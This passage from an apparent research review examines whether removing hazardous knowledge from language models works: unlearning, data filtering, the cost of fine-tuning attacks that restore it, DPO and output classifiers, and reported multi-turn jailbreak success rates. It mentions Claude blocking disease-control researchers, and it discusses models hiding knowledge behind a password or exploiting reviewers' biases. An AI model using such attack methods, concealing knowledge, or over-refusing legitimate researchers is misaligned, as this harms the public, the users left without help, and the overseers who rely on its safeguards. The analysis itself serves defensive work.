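The natural measure is the share of the knowledge that survives the strongest available attack, which is the recovery rate with guessing subtracted. Deeb and Roger describe the developer's task as a contest. The attacker chooses the attack that recovers the most of the held-out facts, V, and the developer chooses the unlearning process U that leaves this attacker with the least:

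best U = argmin over U of (max over attacks of average accuracy on V)

If even the best attack leaves accuracy at chance, removal is complete. Anything between chance and the original accuracy is partial.

An average doesn't show which facts are left, though. Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on ten details, and a model has kept a random 70% of such details. It will have all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The model is nearly useless for the procedure if the missing details can't be found elsewhere, but an attacker who can look them up needs only about three searches to fill the gaps.

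Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, also treat recoverability as a quantity to reduce. They define it as

recoverability = max over a of (average over the forget set of sim(a(Z(x)), y))

Z(x) is the set of activations that a question x produces, a is any method an attacker might use to read an answer from them, and sim measures how close the result is to the true answer y. The developer minimizes this similarity while keeping the model's general usefulness above a chosen minimum. Nobody can try every a, so the method reduces three substitute measures instead. It weakens the parts of the model that respond more strongly to forget-set text than to other text, moves the activations for forgotten answers closer together, and makes those answers less probable.

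On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, this lowered the score of Llama-3.2-3B from 40.4% to 23.6%, slightly below chance, while its MMLU score rose from 62.2% to 63.8%. RMU reached only 30.7%. The results on the invented TOFU authors are harder to read:

| Model and measure | Before unlearning | Never learned the authors | After Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, word overlap with the true answer | 0.926 | 0.386 | 0.018 |
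| Llama-3.2-3B, extraction strength | 0.890 | 0.065 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-4B, word overlap with the true answer | 0.960 | 0.405 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-4B, extraction strength | 0.833 | 0.089 | 0.472 |

Judged by word overlap, both models seem to know much less than models that never learned about the authors. That can't be a lack of knowledge, so the method must have taught them to avoid even plausible guesses. Extraction strength, which tests whether a model can complete an answer, gives a very different result. With the never-taught model as the zero point, the share left in Qwen3-4B is

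(0.472 − 0.089) / (0.833 − 0.089) ≈ 51%

For the Llama model it is about 14%. A developer who reported only the first measure would be claiming complete removal when, by the second measure, the model still had half the knowledge. Yu and colleagues rank methods by a combined forgetting score that leaves out extraction strength.

They also used five styles of prompt to ask the Llama model about the authors, and exact answers appeared in 0.1% of responses, compared with 9.3% before unlearning. This is good evidence about those prompts, but the main experiments include no fine-tuning attack. The definition of recoverability also covers only activations, so it could miss knowledge in the weights that no tested question brings out.

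### A higher cost of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues, who trained protein models without viral proteins, give a clear measure of how much computing it takes to undo the removal. They count a filtered model as recovered when fine-tuning brings it level with an unfiltered model of the same size, and they report the computing used in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each). Recovering the ability to predict viral sequences took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs for a model with 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 for one with 650 million, and 14 to 24 for one with 3 billion. At their prices, an exaFLOP costs about $3.30.

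An attacker can restore the model's performance on viral proteins with little loss on other proteins. In the model with 650 million weights, recovery closed a gap of at least 0.36 in prediction error on viral proteins and raised the error on other proteins by at most 0.026.

These totals overstate the protection where it matters most. The 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs are for a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Recovering proteins from dangerous human pathogens took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6. Influenza A proteins had already been recovered at the first check, for less than $2. A developer should therefore measure the cost of recovering the dangerous part of a subject, not the whole subject.

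Glarou and Jaggi tried to directly increase the amount of training needed to restore filtered knowledge. They pretrained models on filtered text and, at intervals, applied gradient ascent to medical text, which made the models worse at predicting it. To match an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one protected by filtering alone.

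This method may make the medical knowledge harder to relearn than filtering does, but leave more of it in the model. A filtered model never trains on the medical text, but the suppressed model does, even if only to suppress it, so its weights could carry information about that text. The amount of training needed to relearn the knowledge can also be a misleading measure, since Rosati and colleagues slowed relearning just by rescaling a model's weights. Part of a twentyfold increase could come from weights that are hard to train, which a skilled attacker might be able to correct.

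### What a fine-tuning attack costs

The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues on their filtered models used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. They report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is roughly $100.

It is unclear whether the 17 hours cover one run or all four that they carried out. Maiwald and colleagues assume all four, and put a single full run at about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. A rough calculation supports them. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so one run needs

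6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H200 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 34% of that speed, the rate that Maiwald and colleagues assume for their own training, the run takes about 10 hours. At $3 an hour, one attack would cost about $30, or at most about $100 if the 17 hours were for a single run.

However, the filtered models had not fully recovered when the attack ended, so Maiwald and colleagues' estimate that undoing the filter would cost under $100 is probably too low. A more cautious assumption is that the attacker has to put back as much text as the filter removed from the main stage of pretraining, about 42 billion tokens. That is 138 times as long as the attack and would cost between $4,000 and $14,000 at the same price. The cost also rises with the number of weights. For a model 100 times as large, training on that much text would cost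 at least $400,000, which would stop most individuals but not a government.

### Computing, data or expertise

So computing isn't much of a barrier for a model of this size. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be the real bottleneck. Their attack used ready-made documents from WMDP, a benchmark that cost over $200,000. Based on that figure, they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get considerable help from experts. This estimate may be too high, because much of WMDP's budget presumably went on writing and checking thousands of questions, which an attacker doesn't need. But WMDP is a fairly harmless proxy, and truly dangerous documents would be harder to find and judge, so the estimate may also be too low. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the success of an attack.

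Data and expertise are partly the same barrier, because choosing reliable documents about a pathogen takes knowledge of the pathogen. Someone with that knowledge needs the model less than a novice does, and the novice is less able to restore what was removed. This is the best argument that making removed knowledge harder to restore protects against the people a developer most wants to stop.

The argument is much weaker for an open-weight model, because one skilled person could restore the knowledge and publish the new weights for everyone else to download. The difficulty of restoring it would deter novices only until someone did this. A company that keeps its weights and sells fine-tuning as a service doesn't have this problem, because a customer who restores the knowledge has no weights to share.

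### A narrower scope

A developer can also leave most of a subject alone and remove only the details that would help most with a weapon. Measuring this means testing both how much worse the model does on those details and how much worse it does on the harmless material around them.

Maiwald and colleagues compared filters of different breadth. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the training entries, and raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 in a model with 650 million weights. Their broadest filter removed 4.8% of the entries, about 42 times as many, and raised the same model's error by 0.161, so the narrowest filter had 63% of the effect. The error rose mostly on the viral families that each filter removed.

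Part of this efficiency is specific to the data. The models were best at predicting retroviruses, so their performance could drop the most there, and retroviruses make up most of the human-infecting group. Protein databases also label each sequence by virus, whereas a developer filtering text has to decide which paragraphs of a review article count as dangerous.

WMDP can't measure narrow removal well, because its questions cover only material near the dangerous details. A developer who claims to have removed the details needs private questions about them to test that claim, but such questions are hazardous to write and outsiders can't check them.

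### Reasons to stop short of complete removal

Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that the knowledge be hard enough to reach. They leave open whether later research will find a less demanding target that still gives strong enough guarantees.

Complete removal also takes away knowledge that people need. Barez and colleagues give the example of detailed information about software vulnerabilities, which security professionals use every day. They add that a model without this information may overlook vulnerabilities in new code or introduce them itself. This is a strong argument for keeping removal narrow in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same facts. The argument is weaker for knowledge such as how to make a biological virus spread more easily, which few people have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot about.

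A company that keeps control of its model could instead serve those few people by filtering the knowledge out of the model and putting it in a separate database that only trusted users can search, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The filtered model could still use information in its prompt, which is a weakness when anyone can supply the documents but would be useful here.

The claim that partial removal deters weaker attackers has some support too. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people who might misuse a model currently lack the skill to fine-tune one. Even a safeguard that costs $50 to undo could work against them, provided nobody else publishes the restored model. But unlearning methods that fail after a few dozen fine-tuning steps could offer the same protection, so this isn't a reason to prefer partial removal over ordinary suppression.

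### Roger's case for true removal

Fabien Roger argues that developers should aim for true removal, partly because it is easier to test than resistance to prompts. Deeb and Roger cite a case where RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks but failed against ones that people wrote by hand. Retraining the model on some of the facts and testing it on the rest doesn't require anyone to think of the right prompt. Roger also expects this test to work fairly well on a model that deliberately hides what it knows, because training on correct answers should make it try to answer correctly.

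The test works only if fine-tuning can bring out what the weights contain. Suppose a model revealed a fact only when the prompt included a password, and its developer had also made it very hard to fine-tune. Retraining would not bring out the fact, and the developer might conclude that it was gone. Methods that make knowledge harder to recover therefore also make it harder to check how much is left. A developer who uses them should test the model before adding them.

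Roger's other reason concerns attacks by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Making fine-tuning harder doesn't help here, because the model already has its own weights and may be able to use a suppressed fact without ever stating it. If the fact has been removed, the model has to get it from somewhere else. Barez and colleagues discuss a model's knowledge of its own situation, which a developer might want to remove for this reason. A model that knows how people train and judge it could exploit its reviewers' known biases to earn higher scores.

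Roger expects some information of this sort to be very hard for a model to rediscover. A model that thinks for long enough can work out other information, and removing that information helps mainly if the developer monitors the model's written reasoning, where attempts to rediscover it would show. Roger doesn't expect removal to contain a system far more intelligent than people, because more capable models can work out more.

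This is a good reason to want removal, but partial removal can still help against human misuse. A novice who has to spend $10,000 and find an expert may give up, while a misaligned model faces neither obstacle.

Partial removal can also give false assurance. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may pass targeted tests and still show the unwanted behavior in subtler ways. A company that sees its model score no better than chance on WMDP might relax its monitoring or release weights it would otherwise have kept private, which could leave the public worse off than if it had removed nothing.

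### Working out what is missing

Removed knowledge may also come back without any attack, if the model can derive it from the knowledge that remains. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model could rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They also warn that a model without one route to a dangerous chemical may find another that is harder to detect. They report no experiments on either possibility.

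A model can't derive an arbitrary fact, such as which of several similar strains a laboratory used in 1987, but it has a better chance of deriving knowledge that follows from general principles. A weapons procedure probably contains both kinds.

The protein study offers some evidence. At the two largest model sizes, filtering viruses out of the training data hurt predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of whether its proteins stay stable. Stability depends on physical rules that apply to all proteins, so a model can presumably learn much about it from non-viral proteins. Increasing model size also improved the filtered models' predictions for viral mutations about 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' (95% confidence interval 13 to 60%), even though the filtered models had no viral training data.

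The filtered models still fell further behind as they grew, which is evidence against the idea that scale alone makes filtering ineffective. But these models make their predictions in a single pass. A language model that reasons through a problem over thousands of words has much more opportunity to work out the missing knowledge, and the filtering experiments described here did not include one.

### What would count as enough

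A developer who claims to have removed enough harmful knowledge has to say which threats the claim covers. Deeb and Roger propose different evidence for different threats. For ordinary use, direct questions are sufficient. For jailbreaks and other attacks by people who don't already have the information, they recommend retraining the model on some of the facts and testing it on the others. For an attacker who has relevant data but limited computing power, the useful measures are the time and data needed for relearning.

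For an open-weight model, the developer should continue the attack until the knowledge returns. Stopping at a fixed limit, as O'Brien and colleagues did, shows only the minimum effort that attack requires, and a better method might succeed with less. They acknowledge that different attacks could probably extract more from their models. The tests should therefore include several kinds of fine-tuning, rescaled weights, and fine-tuning combined with documents in the prompt, which defeated every defense they tried. A control model that never learned the material would show how much of the recovery was new learning. The test questions should cover the most dangerous details, since the average score for a subject can hide how easily those come back.

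The developer then has to compare how hard it is to recover the knowledge with how hard it is to get the same help elsewhere. Having to spend $5,000 is an obstacle for an attacker whose alternative is months of study, but not for one who can get the answer from another open-weight model of similar ability without fine-tuning. The same safeguard could therefore be enough for the most capable open-weight model available, but add almost nothing to a model when similar ones are unprotected.

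## Training and screening outputs while the knowledge stays

The argument for partial removal relies on output training to handle the harmful knowledge that remains, which is all of it if developers used neither data filtering nor unlearning. Developers usually combine this training with separate classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers.

### From refusals to written policies

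The simplest kind of output training is fine-tuning on examples. The developer collects dangerous requests, pairs each with a refusal or a safe answer, and trains the model to imitate these responses.

Preference training uses comparisons instead. For each prompt, the data contain a better answer and a worse one. In the original version, the developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then uses its scores to train the chatbot. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give its loss as

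L_DPO = −average of log σ(β log P − β log N)

P = π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x), N = π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)

Here y₊ is the preferred answer to prompt x and y₋ is the rejected one. As in NPO, π is the probability from the model in training and π₀ is the probability from the original model. P and N both start at 1, so the loss starts at −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

Suppose the prompt asks for a dangerous protocol. Training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.02 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of the protocol from 0.3 to 0.003, so P is 30 and N is 0.01. With β = 0.1, the term inside σ is 0.1 × (3.4 + 4.6), or 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.37. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers, so it falls whenever the refusal becomes more likely relative to the protocol, whether or not the weights still hold the protocol.

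A newer approach trains the model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a policy. It might allow explanations of how vaccines work but forbid advice on making a virus spread more easily.
2. A model receives the policy along with many prompts. For each prompt it writes out which rules apply and then gives an answer.
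3. Another model grades the results against the policy.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the best examples with the policy left out of the prompt, so that the model learns to recall it. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the policy.

A model trained only on examples of refusals may fail to recognize a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. A model that reasons about the rule behind the refusals is more likely to apply it correctly, but it has to understand the subject. For example, it can't apply a rule against making viruses more transmissible unless it can tell that a particular laboratory step would have that effect.

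One comparison suggests that reasoning helps a model resist attacks. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 88.3% of the time without reasoning and 43.5% with it, and the lower rate is still very high. The two modes may differ in other ways, and the test doesn't show whether xAI trained either of them to reason about a safety policy.

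### Screening prompts and answers

Output training changes the same network that holds the knowledge, so a single jailbreak can be enough to defeat it. A classifier is a separate model that reads the conversation and estimates how likely it is to contain forbidden material. An input classifier checks the prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, so the developer can cut it off partway through. Checking the answer is useful because disguising a question is easier than giving a helpful answer without mentioning the dangerous steps. Users can still ask for an encoded answer, or spread the task over several conversations that each look harmless.

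Developers can train these classifiers on artificial examples. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then uses a language model to generate many prompts and answers from it in different styles and languages. If a new jailbreak appears, the developer can add examples of it and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

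The hard part is choosing the classifier score at which to block a conversation. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and that a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It catches 95 attempts and flags about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct. Many of the people it blocks will be biologists and doctors, because their questions look most like the forbidden ones. A stricter threshold would catch more attackers but also block more biologists and doctors.

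Combining safeguards helps, but less so against someone who can make many attempts. Suppose 10% of jailbreak attempts get a harmful answer from the model, and the classifier misses 5% of those answers. If these failures are independent, a single attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time. Someone who can try 500 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), compared with 5% for someone who loses their account after ten tries. In practice the failures probably aren't independent, since wording that keeps the model from recognizing the subject may do the same to the classifier.

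The protection therefore depends heavily on what the developer knows about its users. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the cases involved gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Anthropic concluded that safeguards need information about users' accounts and institutions, and stored records of what they asked. It also acknowledged that some of this research was linked to state actors who "routinely evade our access controls".

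### What preference training changes inside a model

Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2 medium, a small open model with 24 layers, before and after DPO training against toxic language. They created 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences, though about 6,000 were enough for training. In each pair, GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while they steered it toward abuse. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke extreme language, training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1.

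The researchers had already looked for the source of the toxicity. They trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from ordinary ones and searched the feed-forward layers for value vectors that pointed the same way as the probe. Some promoted swearing and others words such as "idiots". Subtracting one of these vectors from the activations near the end of the original model lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

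DPO barely changed these vectors or the keys that trigger them. Throughout the model, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But the incoming activations moved away from the keys, so the vectors had less effect.

This movement, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, comes from slight changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors are inactive on the toxic prompts, but in GPT-2 an inactive vector still has a small negative weight, so it contributes a little. Each layer has 4,096 value vectors, and their contributions add up.

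If DPO only steers activations around the toxic keys, strengthening those keys should undo it. Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of them by 10, so any remaining match counted ten times as much. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the change.

Andrew Lee, who led this study, later helped revise it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, the researchers set chosen feed-forward neurons (each one key-value pair) to their average activations after DPO and measured how far toxicity fell. If the toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, changing only those should have reproduced most of it.

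| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect | Original with four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons explained less than a quarter of DPO's effect in every model. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of these neurons pushed the model less toward toxicity after DPO, while the others pushed it more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups, according to whether the neuron's value vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training.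 Changing all four groups had about as much effect as DPO, and more in two models.

The changes are also very small. Yang and colleagues edited 55% of Llama's feed-forward neurons by 1% each, without any training, and the toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same score as after DPO. The edit damaged the model's ability to continue Wikipedia sentences somewhat more than DPO did. They conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the model might expose them. They didn't test this in their main experiments, which reproduce DPO's effect but don't try to reverse it.

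The revision changes the explanation more than the conclusion, since neither study found that DPO had removed anything. That fits the wrapper explanation of why fine-tuning restores unlearned facts. The seven-key attack worked on GPT-2 medium, where the toxic neurons explained more of DPO's effect than in any other model, so it may not work on Llama. Both studies concern a tendency rather than knowledge, and GPT-2 medium can't produce much information about virology. For weapons knowledge, the closest evidence is the earlier finding that training after pretraining leaves stored facts largely in place.

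### The case for leaving the knowledge in

Some researchers think it can be better for a model to learn about harmful material. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that output training tends to bypass toxicity rather than eliminate it. They reasoned that if a model will keep some ability to produce toxic text anyway, that ability may be easier to control when the model represents toxicity clearly.

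They first tested the idea on a tiny network that had to represent 12 features in only four dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and adding more examples of them reduced the difference.

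For the main experiment, the researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, on a filtered collection of web pages. They kept the amount of clean text the same and varied the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, from 0 to 25% of the data. Toxicity detection improved as the share of 4chan posts rose, and probes found a clearer toxicity signal inside the model trained with the most posts than in the one trained with none.

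The researchers then tried to make each model less toxic. One method was DPO. Another was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. These are some of the results, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Pretraining data | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
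| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after either treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. Toxicity after steering was lowest when about 10% of the training data was toxic, although Li and colleagues expect the best share to vary between models.

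This is good evidence about toxicity, but weapons knowledge is different. The clean model still scored 41.4 on the ToxiGen prompts, so leaving out 4chan hadn't prevented toxicity. A model can build an insult from ordinary words and attitudes that appear all over the web, but it can't build an obscure laboratory detail that way, and filtering worked well in O'Brien and colleagues' biology tests. The experiment compares output training with filtering that hardly works, so it doesn't show that output training would beat an effective filter.

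Whoever runs the model also controls the steering, and without steering, the model trained on toxic data was the more toxic of the two. Li and colleagues also attacked both models with an automated search for jailbreak prompts. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% of requests to the model trained on toxic data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two models under strong steering is 15 of the 200 requests and could be chance.

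A model needs some knowledge to recognize harm, but the knowledge can be in a separate classifier, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to filter documents. A company could pair a model that lacks the knowledge with a classifier that spots requests for it. This works less well when recognizing the danger takes expertise, as it might with an unfamiliar experiment that has a hidden risk.

The stronger reason to leave knowledge in is that some people, such as vaccine researchers, need it, and a developer can restrict them less than the public. Output safeguards can still block these users by mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A developer can correct a mistake like this by changing the researchers' permissions,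 but that wouldn't help if the model had never learned about hantaviruses.

### How often output safeguards fail

Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from five companies, using about 30,000 single prompts and 7,000 attacks spread over several messages. The longer attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had the highest rate.

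These rates cover many kinds of forbidden content, including hate speech and profanity, and the testers chose difficult prompts. The rates therefore don't measure the chance of getting instructions for a biological weapon. The tests also left out the content filters that companies add to their products, so they measure output training with little help from classifiers.

A model's score on single prompts was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks over a longer conversation. The success rate rose from 2.2% for single prompts to 11.2% for longer attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% on Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova models resisted longer attacks better than single prompts. A company that tested only single prompts would have ranked these models in the wrong order for resistance to longer attacks.

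In July 2026, Constantin reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages, by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. The 88% success rate in the article's headline matches the figure for Grok in the May report, so it covers much more than biological weapons. "Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from textbook history to a working method. The tests show that people can get past these safeguards quickly, but not how much the answers would help an attacker.

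Two months later, the BBC reported a similar result for Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, models from the Chinese company Moonshot (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). The security company Mindgard said a jailbreak it discovered in July got the models to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the jailbroken models would discuss any topic and even suggest other harmful ones. Moonshot began an internal review and discussed the findings with Mindgard.

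Failures also happen outside tests. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users asked for these recipes from the summer of 2025 onward. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but only after the users had their answers. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. A developer that leaves the knowledge in the model has to keep making this trade-off.

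### When the weights are public

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to defeat its classifiers, because they are separate programs that run on the developer's servers and the user can leave them out.

The output training does come with the weights, but it is easy to undo. Lee and colleagues cite other researchers who reversed it with as few as 100 fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning also quickly defeated circuit breaking, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted it much longer.

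Many attackers wouldn't need to fine-tune. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* describes an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, in which attacks over several messages succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time. When researchers find a jailbreak in a closed model, the developer can block it for every user the same day. Moonshot can do this on its own Kimi service, but it can't change copies of the weights people have already downloaded.

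Output safeguards still have some value for open-weight models. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which could run classifiers. Refusals may also stop someone who is only curious and gives up easily. Neither safeguard would stop a determined person who can run the model on their own hardware.

### From "erasure fails" to "train the outputs"

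In the argument for partial removal, developers should train the model's outputs because they can't erase harmful knowledge. This doesn't follow, because output training doesn't erase the knowledge either. If leaving knowledge in the weights rules out imperfect unlearning, it rules out output training too. Distilling a suppressed model into a fresh network can remove the knowledge, but it costs far more. The argument needs another reason to prefer output training, such as cost, ease of testing or closed weights.

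Output training can change a model's behavior with a few thousand examples. It can also take account of context, so a model can explain a virus to a student but refuse to help someone enhance it, whereas many unlearning methods also damage harmless knowledge of virology. However, in Yang and colleagues' experiments, DPO more than doubled Llama's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, although it had little effect on GPT-2. Classifiers add computation to every conversation, and their false alarms block harmless requests. The case for controlling outputs instead of removing knowledge is strongest for a finished model in a field like cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It is weaker for a new model, since filtering the training data also takes little computation.

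The premise about testing is mostly false. Developers can easily check how a model answers ordinary questions and measure how often it gives real users dangerous answers. But Conley and Chang's results show that a model's behavior on one kind of prompt is a poor guide to its behavior on another, and nobody can try every jailbreak, which is one of Roger's reasons for preferring removal. Output training has an advantage only after a failure, when a developer that controls the model can find the problem in its records and fix it.

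That advantage and most of the case for output training depend on closed weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, attackers have to go through the outputs, so it makes sense to put defenses there. The company can add classifiers, limit repeated attempts, check who its users are and block new jailbreaks as they appear. The GPT-5 answers show that these measures don't make the model safe against every user, but they give the company ways to respond that unlearning doesn't provide.

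The premise holds less well if the company sells fine-tuning, because the company would have to screen customers' training data and keep running its classifiers on the resulting models. It doesn't hold for an open-weight release, where the failure of erasure is a reason to filter the training data or keep the weights private. It also doesn't hold if someone steals a closed model. The thief would get all the knowledge that output training left in place, but not what the developer filtered out before training.
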